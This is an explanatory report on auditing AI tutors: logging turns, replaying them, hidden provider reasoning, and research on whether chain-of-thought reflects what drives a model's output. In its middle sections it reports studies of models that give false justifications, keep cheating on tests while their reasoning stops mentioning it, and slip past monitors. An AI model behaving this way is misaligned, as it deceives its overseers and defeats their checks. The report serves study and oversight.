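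The classifier mislabeled 3x + 2 = 21 as a new exercise that the student had copied out. Subtracting 2 is good advice for that equation, so the hint module and the wording model both worked correctly. The developer should add this message to the classifier's test set and look for others like it. Because the system didn't record a wrong attempt, its estimate of the student's skill with brackets stays at 0.40, which will be too high at the start of the next turn.

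In the second case, the checker found the mistake, but the hint module helped with the step after it. The developer could change the module's instructions so that a hint always addresses the first error the checker reports. A teacher can judge better than a developer whether that rule makes sense, because a teacher would let some mistakes pass for now.

The third record looks fine until the final text, where the wording model departed from the message it received. Here the developer needs a check that compares each reply with that message, and a count of how often the two disagree.

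A developer can usually find the fault by reading down the record to the first entry that a competent mathematics teacher would reject. This method fails if the record is incomplete or the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong, every later entry can agree with it and still mislead the student. The order of entries also does not prove that an earlier error caused a later one. To test whether the wrong label caused the fault, the developer can correct the label by hand and rerun the remaining steps several times. If the hint about the bracket now appears consistently, the label was the cause.

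### Replaying a turn

Replaying a turn requires everything that went into it: the model version, its settings, the full prompt, the conversation so far, the student-model estimate before the turn, the results of any tool calls and the retrieved text. The log needs a copy of the retrieved text because a link to the course page would lead to a different version if the teacher has since corrected the page.

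The log needs to record both the model that a program requests and the model that responds, because the two can differ. A program might ask for "gpt-4" and get a reply from "gpt-4-0613". OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, lists a separate field for each in *Gen AI*. A developer who logs only the request could replay the turn months later on a different model without noticing.

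The parts of an agent that run on fixed rules will replay exactly. Given the same attempt count and mastery estimate, the orchestrator in ES-LLMs will always choose the same action. A language model, however, picks each next word fragment partly by chance, and the temperature setting controls how much chance matters. Kadir used a low temperature of 0.3 and logged it for each run, along with the limit on reply length. Some models also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result "more likely". Tiny rounding differences on the provider's computers can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

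Newer models give developers less control over reasoning than older ones did. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 automatically determines when and how much to reason before replying, and returns an error if a request tries to turn reasoning off. OpenAI lets developers choose a level of reasoning effort, but the available levels depend on the model, so a setting in an old log may have no equivalent once OpenAI retires that model.

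One replay therefore proves little. If twenty replays produce the advice about subtracting 2 nineteen times, the fault is systematic. If they never produce it, the developer still can't rule out the fault, because one that occurs in one run out of twenty has a 36% chance of not appearing in twenty replays (0.95 to the power of 20). It takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once. The original log remains the only reliable evidence of what this student received.

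### Recording standards

A school that uses several products will want the products' records in a common format. Two standards describe learning events and a set of conventions describes calls to language models, but none of the three covers a tutor's decisions.

The Experience API (xAPI) records short statements of an actor, a verb and an object, such as "student s-4821 attempted exercise 14", and sends them to a database called a learning record store. The current version, xAPI 2.0, dates from October 2023, according to Dublin Core's *Experience API*, and IEEE (2023) lists it as the active standard IEEE 9274.1.1-2023. ISO (2025) published an international version, ISO/IEC/IEEE 39274-1-1:2025, in October 2025. In *AI-driven formative assessment and adaptive learning in data-science education* (2025), researchers converted a course chatbot's raw logs into xAPI statements and uploaded them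 to a learning record store, where they could analyse them alongside other course activity.

In the equation example, xAPI can record that the student submitted a line and received a hint. It can also record that the tutor chose a minimal hint, but the standard does not define a shared vocabulary for such choices. One vendor may write "HINT_MIN" and another "nudge" for the same action, so a school that combines their records will have to translate between the terms.

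Caliper has a similar structure but a more controlled vocabulary. The current version, 1EdTech's *Caliper Analytics 1.2 Specification* (2020), predates ChatGPT by more than two years. It defines 21 specific types of event, including posting a message, viewing a page and receiving a grade. The actor is usually a person but doesn't have to be, so an AI tutor's reply can be an event. No type covers classifying a request, estimating mastery or choosing between a hint and an explanation. Developers can put such details in an "extensions" field, but they again have to invent the names.

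Institutions are nevertheless connecting AI tools to Caliper. The *Newsletter Spring 26* (2026) of AI ALOE, a US research institute for adult and online learning, reports that a team at Georgia Tech has mapped the events of its AI tools to the standard. The team planned to test data capture for a full semester in two versions of a course on AI, one with 500 students and the other with 150.

OpenTelemetry covers the software operations in a turn, which learning standards leave out. It records each timed operation, such as a model call or a search, as a span. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the model, its settings, the number of tokens, retrieved documents, tool calls and evaluation results. In the equation example, these fields could hold the algebra checker's input and output and the result of the check on drafts. OpenTelemetry has no fields for the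 student's intent, the teaching action, the mastery estimate or a teacher's edit.

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out instructions, messages and replies, because these are often large and sensitive. A developer who keeps the default settings would have a log of how long the model took and how many tokens it produced, but not the student's line or the hint.

These conventions are also unfinished. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) explains that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, when it released version 1.42.0 of its core conventions. The GenAI conventions still have "Development" status, and they had no official release of their own as of August 21, 2026. Their field names may change, so a log should record which version it follows.

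For now, a tutoring project probably needs to keep its own record, like the one for the equation, as the main copy. It can export the learning events to xAPI or Caliper and the technical steps to OpenTelemetry, with the same turn number in each so that someone can match the records later.

### What to keep, and how to notice a missing record

Storing everything in full on every turn is wasteful. If a prompt is 1,500 words long and a class produces 600 turns in a lesson, a log that repeats the prompt each time stores 900,000 words. The developer can save each version of a prompt, answer key or course text once and store only its version number with the turn. The log should include in full the student's message, the labels, the estimate, the action, the tool results, the final text and any human edit, because these are short and hard to reconstruct. Rejected drafts and long reasoning are better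 suited to summaries, at least on turns that nobody has flagged. If a language model writes those summaries, they can contain mistakes, so the originals should stay available until someone has had a chance to check the summaries against them.

OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems with sensitive data store the content separately and put only a reference to it in the technical log. This suits schools because a developer investigating slow replies can see the timings without reading students' messages, and the school can delete a message without losing the record that a turn took place.

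The log also needs a way to follow one student across turns without using their name. 1EdTech distinguishes anonymising a record, which nobody can reverse, from depersonalising it, which the school can reverse if necessary. A teacher who wants to help student s-4821 needs a depersonalised record, with the list that links pseudonyms to names stored elsewhere under stricter access. A pseudonym doesn't protect much if the student types "it's Maya again" in the chat, so the free text needs its own check for names.

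The software can number every turn and every step within it so that gaps are easy to detect. If turn 7 follows turn 5, turn 6 is missing. The log should also avoid blank fields, because a blank could mean that a checker did not run, ran and found nothing, or failed. Each of these calls for a different response, so each should have its own value. Developers should also find out whether their monitoring software saves every turn or only a sample. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but it may not include the particular hint a teacher is asking about.

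To make alterations detectable, the software can calculate a fingerprint, or hash, from the contents of each record and include it in the next record. If someone later changes the hint in turn 6, that record's fingerprint will no longer match the copy in turn 7. A vendor that controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so it should send the latest one to the school every day. The school can then check that the log up to that point still produces the same fingerprint.

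This conflicts with deletion if the fingerprint covers the student's words directly, because removing the words makes the record impossible to verify. One solution is to fingerprint the message separately, together with a random number so that nobody can guess a short message from the fingerprint, and include only that fingerprint in the record. The school can then delete the message and the random number without breaking the chain. But the chain only protects a record after the software has written it, so it doesn't prevent the software from recording a wrong label.

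### What an outside provider keeps back

Most schools will use a model that belongs to another company. The tutor's developer can still log everything their own software sends, receives or calculates, which covers nearly every entry in the table. A school that buys a finished product depends on the vendor to export these entries, and should ask for them before signing a contract. Neither can get the model's full reasoning from the main commercial providers.

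OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Developers can request a summary, and can receive the reasoning in encrypted form to pass back to the model on later turns. Anthropic similarly returns Claude's full reasoning only as an encrypted block. The readable text is always a summary, which some models omit unless the developer asks for it. In *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, McCanna describes opening a coding agent's stored logs and finding a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been. McCanna warns readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail, and adds that the full text requires an enterprise agreement.

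The encrypted blocks also complicate replays. According to Anthropic's help pages, on several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. An outside auditor who replays a conversation from a separate account will therefore lack part of what the model originally had. Anthropic also notes that the blocks can contain private information that doesn't appear in a transcript, so a school that stores them may be keeping details about students that it cannot read or search.

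Reasoning summaries are sometimes missing. According to a reply giving OpenAI's internal position in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, this was known and expected behaviour for the older o3 model, particularly when it had access to tools. Another user reported empty summaries from GPT-5.2 in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. An empty field could mean that the model did not reason, that the provider sent no summary or that the tutor's software lost it. The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenTelemetry has a field for, helps to distinguish these cases. If the model used 50 reasoning tokens and the summary is empty, the model reasoned but the summary text is missing.

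The restriction may extend beyond reasoning. A forum post, *Fable 5 as an agent*, quotes an Amazon guide which says that developers using Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud service also receive a summary of the text it writes between tool calls, in place of the text itself. The evidence is thin, but developers can easily test the claim. It matters for tutors that write a diagnosis between looking up the exercise and composing the hint.

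When the provider withholds the model's reasoning, one option is for the developer to request a short written analysis as part of the model's ordinary output and hide it from the student, as Gabelmann and colleagues do in MALA's hint and feedback modules. The tutor's software can log this text in full, but the analysis is written on request and may differ from the withheld reasoning.

The other option is to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on computers the school or university controls. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to do this with the company's open-weight models, which do provide their raw reasoning. The guide tells developers to drop most of that reasoning from the conversation once the model gives its final answer, so the software has to save it as the model produces it. Gabelmann and colleagues favour locally run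 models mainly for privacy and independence, but point out that public institutions currently have little choice but to use outside providers.

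## Testing whether written reasoning explains the output

A developer who runs an open-weight model, or who asks for a short analysis before each reply as MALA does, gets a text that appears to explain the reply. In the equation example, this text contains the diagnosis that the student multiplied x by 3 but not the 2. The hint about the bracket fits that diagnosis, but the model could also have sent it because the exercise contains a bracket, or because the answer key starts by expanding one. To find out which explanation is true, the developer has to change something and compare the results, because rereading the text will not show it.

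Faithfulness is how well written reasoning reflects what produced the output. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect a given fault from the material available to them. Reasoning can be faithful but too hard for a teacher to check, and a line that reveals a fault can appear even in unfaithful reasoning.

### How plausible reasoning can mislead

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and, when a model changed its answer to match, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian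 magazine Exame. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

Both models are old, but a tutor's prompt may contain many things that could work like a planted hint, such as an answer key, a teacher's note about the student, or the student's remark that a friend got 19/3.

Models can also produce misleading reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on. The low rates are reassuring, but the test detects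 only reasoning that leads to a contradiction.

Failing to mention a hint does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, either. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. A tutor's reasoning might never refer to the answer key but still follow the key's method line by line.

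### Four access tiers and four properties

People who disagree about reasoning text are sometimes looking at different texts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank four tiers of access by how close they are to the model's computation.

- Tier I is the internal computation, including the activations, which are the numbers a model calculates as it reads and writes.
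- Tier II is the raw reasoning text that the model generates before its answer.
- Tier III is a processed version of that text, such as a provider's summary.
- Tier IV is the explanation that users see in an interface or report.

Each step from Tier I to Tier IV can remove or distort information. A provider's summary may omit that the model's reasoning went back and forth between two diagnoses, so the decision looks more certain to the teacher than it was. A developer who uses a commercial model typically gets Tier III at best, and a line of explanation beside a hint on a teacher's screen is Tier IV.

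Li and colleagues also separate four properties that people tend to run together when they call a system transparent.

| Property | Question | What it would mean for the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | The log contains the diagnosis about the 2 |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the output? | The missing multiplication really led the model to its hint |
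| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect a particular fault? | A checker that reads the turn can tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can someone isolate a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | A developer can alter one place in the model and predictably change whether it notices the mistake |

On this account, faithfulness requires that the activations encode the content of the reasoning step and that this encoding contribute to the output. Monitorability depends on who or what is monitoring, and the monitor has to beat a simple baseline on new cases. If 90 of 100 hints are sound, a program that approves every hint is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 unsound ones.

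#### A monitor that failed

Li and colleagues ran two case studies on open-weight models to show that these properties do not always occur together. In one, DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, and suppressed it while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. The evidence that the written step has a counterpart in the computation is modest, particularly because the researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases.

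A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, but calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across the analyses of three different models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case it accepted a fluent account of a memory overflow that could not occur.

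The jury's failure does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Two people who had the same material as the jury agreed with each other moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the jury's agreement with either person was only about 0.15. The jury would probably do better on an ordinary sample, because the researchers deliberately overrepresented cases that monitors get wrong. A second jury, with models from three companies, beat the baseline by 71% to 53% on the simpler question of whether an analysis was correct. It makes sense for a school to test the checker before blaming the tutor's reasoning, because longer explanations won't help a checker that cannot recognise a wrong one.

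#### A monitor that succeeded

The other study used 398 multiple-choice questions. The researchers told the model that a Stanford professor had endorsed a particular wrong answer, and the model chose that answer in 112 cases. It had answered 48 of those questions correctly without being told the professor's opinion. A monitor, GPT-5.4, correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones in all 22 cases of a balanced set.

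The monitor scored 22 out of 22, but it had the answer key. A rule that looked only at the final answer would have scored the same, so the test couldn't show any benefit from the reasoning text. The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the selected cases, but seven attempts to find a compact part of the model where the professor's opinion took effect all failed. The mechanism may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

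Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about reasoning text should publish a short "licensing statement" listing what the evidence supports, what it does not support and what remains an assumption. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. On the evidence above, the university may use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases. It may assume only provisionally that the answer is based on the stated reasoning, until someone tests this. It may not show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

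### The answer-key audit

AI tutors often have an answer key, so a teacher may want to know whether an explanation works towards the answer or only justifies one the model already had. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, tested this on 1,000 grade-school word problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote a step-by-step explanation of each problem under three conditions. It saw the question alone, the question with the correct answer in a private teacher's note, or the question with a wrong answer in the note, which was always the correct answer plus 1.

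The researchers cut each explanation off at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and told the model to answer at each point. They scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model answers correctly after reading only a tenth of an explanation, it could produce the answer long before the written reasoning reached it.

They summarise the five scores as the area under a curve. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the calculation is:

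area = (later checkpoint − earlier checkpoint) × (earlier score + later score) ÷ 2

The four areas add up to between 0 and 0.90. The total cannot reach 1 because the first checkpoint is at 10%. A higher total means the correct answer was available earlier.

One problem, about soil for flowers, has the answer 3. The model gave these answers at the five checkpoints:

| Explanation and test | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
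|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the key | 10 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Written with the key, key visible during the test | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.900 |
| Written with the key, key hidden during the test | 6 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0.375 |

In the last row, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The stretches from 10% to 25% and from 25% to 50% add nothing. The stretch from 50% to 75% adds 0.25 × (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.125, and the one from 75% to 100% adds 0.25 × (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.25. The total is 0.375.

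#### What hiding the key revealed

The researchers first ran the test with the key still in the prompt. At the 10% checkpoint, the model answered 99.7% of problems correctly, compared with 11.3% for explanations written without a key. But the model could still read the key during the test, and it answered 99.8% of problems correctly when given the key and no explanation. The 99.7% result therefore doesn't show that the explanations written with the key were a pretence.

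Shen and colleagues therefore kept the explanations the same and removed the key from the prompt. Accuracy at the 10% checkpoint fell from 0.997 to 0.126, almost the same as for explanations written without a key. The median area fell from 0.900 to 0.375, identical to the median for those explanations. On the 746 problems where both explanations ended with the correct answer, the average difference in area was −0.0086, indistinguishable from zero. The flower problem was not typical, because its explanation written with the key did reach the answer earlier.

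The key still affected the tutor's final answers. Accuracy was 0.782 with the question alone, rose to 0.891 with a correct key and fell to 0.613 with a wrong one. Of the 387 wrong answers in the wrong-key condition, 272 were the planted number. If a teacher mistypes the key for 3(x + 2) = 21 as x = 6, a tutor like this one could write an ordinary-looking derivation that ends at 6.

A developer needs to test the tutoring agent with the answer key visible, hidden and changed. Testing only with the key visible can lead the developer to reject a sound explanation, and testing only with it hidden can miss the influence of a wrong key.

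The numbers may not carry over to other tutors. Shen and colleagues tested one model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on problems with whole-number answers. They gave the model one deterministic attempt at each checkpoint and used only one kind of wrong answer key. A stronger model might detect that the key is wrong, or might write more convincing reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. The method also needs answers that a program can mark, so it is hard to apply to comments on an essay.

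### Changing one input in a tutor

A developer can use the same idea without calculating any areas by changing one input to a saved turn, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reply and the stated reason change together.

1. Replay the original turn about twenty times to see how much the reply and the reasoning vary by chance.
2. Change one input, and write down in advance what a sound tutor would do differently.
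3. Replay the changed turn the same number of times.
4. Ask someone who does not know which version they are reading to label the kind of help in each reply and, separately, the reason in each reasoning text.
5. Compare how often each label appears in the two versions.

For the equation, three changes are particularly useful.

| Input | Change | Sound result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | x = 5 becomes x = 6 | The tutor keeps its diagnosis and flags the key | The tutor steers the student towards 6, and the reasoning presents this as algebra |
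| Student's error | 3x + 2 = 21 becomes 3x + 6 = 21, then 3x = 27 | The reason and the hint both move from the bracket to the subtraction | The reason changes, but the tutor still sends the hint about the bracket |
| Stated preference | The student adds "I like seeing the full method" | The tutor follows the course rules, and the reasoning mentions the request if it affected the help | The tutor gives fuller help and attributes it to weak algebra |

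Suppose the tutor points to the bracket in 19 of 20 original runs and 18 of 20 runs with the subtraction error. Its hint then barely depends on the student's mistake, even if the log gives a specific diagnosis. A teacher reading one turn at a time would probably never notice this.

If the hint and the reason do change together, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because both may depend on the student's line without the hint depending on the reason. To check, the developer can edit the reasoning and leave the student's line unchanged, a kind of controlled edit that Li and colleagues suggest. For example, the developer could replace "multiplied x by 3 but not the 2" with "subtracted incorrectly" and let the model continue from there. If the tutor still points to the bracket, the written diagnosis did not determine the hint. A model might also ignore the edit because the new diagnosis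 is clearly wrong, so the developer should try edits that are plausible for the student's work. The developer can make these edits with an open-weight model, or in a modular tutor where one component passes its diagnosis to another as text.

#### Preferences that arrive by another route

How faithfully a model's written reasoning explains its output also depends on where a user's preference appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views or whether the user was an expert or a novice. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's e-mails. Some versions summarized the preference plainly, while others required the model to infer it from raw material.

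When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Just mentioning the preference did not count. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

The paper's measure of silent influence is easy to apply to a tutor:

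silent influence = share of replies that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of a tutor's replies follow a preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all replies (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of it in the reasoning. A developer should calculate this share separately for preferences that students type into the chat and for those that the tutor retrieves from a profile or last week's notes. Prompt instructions do not reliably fix the problem. Asking models to name their sources narrowed the gap in recording between the two routes on only seven of the 15 models, in some cases because the reasoning recorded preferences from the user's message less often. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

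### Correct answers with invalid steps

Even if the reasoning did lead to the answer, its steps can be wrong. A tutor might solve 3(x + 2) = 21 by writing "21 ÷ 3 = 7, and 3 + 2 = 5, so x = 5." The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but nothing in the equation justifies adding 3 and 2. The second step should be 7 − 2 = 5.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give correct answers with invalid reasoning. They used artificial school-maths problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch, using only valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

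On problems with 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. An algebra checker that confirms each sum would miss such a mistake in a tutor's reasoning. The developer needs a check that each step follows from the exercise, since a correct final answer does not prove that the explanation is safe to show a student.

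The researchers also trained models on solutions taken from unrelated problems. These models still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mostly the shorter ones, even though every solution they wrote belonged to a different problem. So a model can learn to write solution-like text that is logically unconnected to its answer.

These models had only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to leading systems. The study also measured whether the reasoning was valid, not whether it was faithful. The pattern still seems likely to matter for tutors. A developer who checks the reasoning on easy exercises cannot assume that it will hold up on harder ones.

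### Why rewarding tidy explanations can backfire

A vendor that tries to improve a model's reasoning by training it to write explanations teachers like could make that reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour. In OpenAI research from 2025, which Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises, researchers penalised a model's written reasoning during training. The model then cheated less often but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

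If a vendor trains a tutor on teachers' ratings of its reasoning, the tutor could learn to write reasoning that teachers rate highly without changing how it chooses its hints. For example, teachers would rate "The student forgot to distribute the 3" highly whether or not it influenced the hint. They would probably give a low rating to "The key starts with 3x + 6, so point to the first line that differs", although it would be much more informative to a developer if it were true.

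*Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of that model's safety report, quotes Google's policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A tutoring vendor could do the same by rewarding accurate diagnoses and useful replies without scoring the hidden reasoning. It could then build the explanation shown to teachers from recorded facts, such as the result of the algebra check and the chosen teaching action.

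In toy experiments in the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning. Penalising a tutor for telling students about the answer key might similarly remove mentions of the key from the log. This is speculative, but a developer can check for it by repeating the wrong-key test after each round of training.

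Most schools will never train a model, but they can create a weaker version of the same pressure when they choose prompts, for example if a developer tries ten and keeps the one with the most convincing reasoning. It is safer to keep the prompt that does best when the inputs change.

### Imperfect reasoning can still reveal faults

Written reasoning can still be useful when it doesn't fully explain the output. For example, it can show a teacher that the tutor misread 3x + 2 as 3x − 2. In the OpenAI research that Naru News summarises, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating on programming tests, while one that could also read the reasoning caught 95%.

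Giving a monitor more text can also make it less accurate. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of cases. The reasoning may have made suspicious actions seem justified. The institute also notes that models from the same family may share blind spots, which is a good reason not to let a tutor's own model check its work.

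*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for useful monitoring: the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the text must add something to what the actions already show. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still readable. In tutoring, the first condition may be the least likely to hold, because a current model can probably produce a good hint about one bracket without writing any reasoning first.

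A developer can measure whether the reasoning helps a checker find faults by collecting, say, 40 tutoring turns with known faults and 40 sound ones. An automatic checker judges all 80 from the student's message and the tutor's reply, then judges them again with the reasoning included. If missed faults fall from 16 to 6 and false alarms stay level, the reasoning is worth including. If errors rise, the checker should work without it. The developer should also test the reasoning with teachers, since text that helps a program may not help a person who has only a few seconds to read it.

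In daily use, the written reasoning is most useful for finding things to check. For example, if it contains "the key gives 19/3", the developer can check the answer key. The developer learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, because the model may have left out something that influenced its output.

### What probes can add for developers

Developers who run an open-weight model can also examine its activations. They can train a probe, a small classifier that uses those activations to predict something, such as whether the model has identified an error. Google includes probes among the safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi.

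Probes can look more informative than they are. In the security study, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the reasoning contained particular steps. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a simple classifier that read only the words did about as well. The model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, so the probes may have detected what it was reading rather than what had produced its answer. The researchers got evidence of influence only when they suppressed one of the directions the probes had found and the model's verdicts changed.

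A tutor's developer could train a probe on the model's activations to detect when a student forgot to distribute, and compare it with a classifier that reads the same text. If the probe does better, it may be picking up cases where the model's activations encoded the mistake but its written reasoning gave a different diagnosis. The developer would then suppress the direction the probe found, test random directions for comparison, and see whether the hints about brackets disappear. This takes labelled examples, specialist skill and direct access to the model, so it makes more sense for a vendor investigating a recurring fault than for a school looking into one bad hint.

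## Turning records into a view teachers can use

Few teachers will replay a turn or train a probe, so they need a quick way to find the students and replies that deserve a closer look. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* uses records from an introductory programming class in which 22 students held 230 help sessions with an AI tutor. At an assumed four minutes per session, reading them all would take 15 hours and 20 minutes.

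A developer can turn such records into four kinds of view. The reading times are rough estimates, and the one for summaries assumes 20 seconds per summary.

| View | What the teacher reads | Time for 230 sessions | What the teacher can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Every message | Over 15 hours | The reasons behind the agent's replies |
| Session summaries | A short account of each session | About 77 minutes | Anything the summarising model left out or got wrong |
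| Class-level patterns | Common questions and mistakes | A few minutes | One student with an unusual problem |
| Live alerts | Flagged sessions only | Depends on the number of alerts | Every problem the detector overlooks |

### Reading and grading whole conversations

Some teachers read transcripts because they grade them. LLteacher, the statistics homework tool, is meant to work this way. Furfaro and Mosciatti expect grading the transcripts to expose students who try to get around the guided process, and to let instructors comment on how well students work with AI. They had not yet tried the tool with a class, and the sample conversations in their paper are simulated.

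LLteacher is also supposed to let students make mistakes without losing marks, which is hard to reconcile with grading them on the transcript that contains those mistakes. A student who fears losing marks for writing 3x + 2 = 21 has a reason to solve the problem elsewhere and paste in a correct line.

Mike Kentz, who has taught middle school, high school and college, also grades students' chats with AI. According to EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, Kentz caps each conversation at around ten messages to keep the grading manageable. Students help write the grading criteria by comparing a strong chat with a poor one, and they reflect on their work before and after. At two minutes per conversation, a teacher could read thirty of these chats, or about 300 messages, in an hour.

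A teacher who grades the student's half of a chat can easily overlook the agent's half. If the agent wrongly approved the equation 3x + 2 = 21 and the student continued from there, the teacher might mark the student down for following bad advice. The grading form should have a place to record the agent's errors, so that the teacher can excuse the student and report them to the developer.

Reading conversations live is less popular. In a Delft design thesis, *Co-Creating a Human-Centered AI Learning System for the Future of Education*, Krullaars (2026) showed two educators a deliberately extreme prototype called "Big Brother", which displayed a student's chat in real time with buttons for rating the AI's replies. Both liked the idea of control but disliked this form of it, because stepping in felt like interrupting a personal conversation. Four educators who reviewed a later version did not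 want to read every chat log. They asked for signs that a student was struggling, inactive or off topic, and for a way to check the AI's facts.

### Session summaries from a second model

MRDash, the dashboard built for the programming class data, gives teachers summaries instead of transcripts. A tutor AI helps the student, and a filter removes sensitive information before the system stores the conversation. When the session ends, a separate reflection AI reads the record and writes a three-part report.

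- It sorts the student's prompts into types and groups them as planning (understanding the task and choosing an approach), monitoring (tracking progress and fixing errors) or optimisation (improving a solution).
- It writes a short account of what the student was probably trying to do, where they had difficulty and how the session developed.
- It lists possible risks, such as relying on direct answers, with brief notes to guide the teacher's follow-up.

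The teacher can open a class overview, a list of students or the report on a single session, but not the conversation. Besides the amount of reading, the design sessions with instructors and students raised concerns that students who feel watched may stop asking candid questions, and that even with the data, instructors find it hard to tell productive use from over-reliance.

Six university instructors and eight students then tried the prototype at a three-hour workshop, where they had about 30 minutes to explore the 230 sessions under pseudonyms. On a 1-to-5 scale, the instructors gave it an average of 4.67 for saving time, 4.50 for being understandable, 4.50 for usefulness, 4.17 for privacy and 4.00 for trustworthiness. The students gave the summaries an average of 4.00 for helping them learn, 4.25 for comfort with what teachers would see and 4.38 for willingness to receive them.

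All six instructors gave trustworthiness a 4, although the prototype did not let them compare a summary with the conversation behind it. Their ratings therefore indicate that the summaries looked credible, but a fluent, mistaken summary would look credible too. One instructor asked for an option to inspect the details for at-risk students, and another suggested letting students choose how much to show. The instructors also wanted to sort the student list, see the class's frequent questions and mistakes, and follow changes over time.

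Students were generally happy to share a summary of their questions, their progress and the concepts they found difficult. One did not want to share the wording of the chat or the number of questions, in case the instructor thought they had asked too many. Another wanted to keep immature ideas and incorrect hypotheses private. A third warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism, in ways that affect grades, would set students against teachers and put students off using AI tools.

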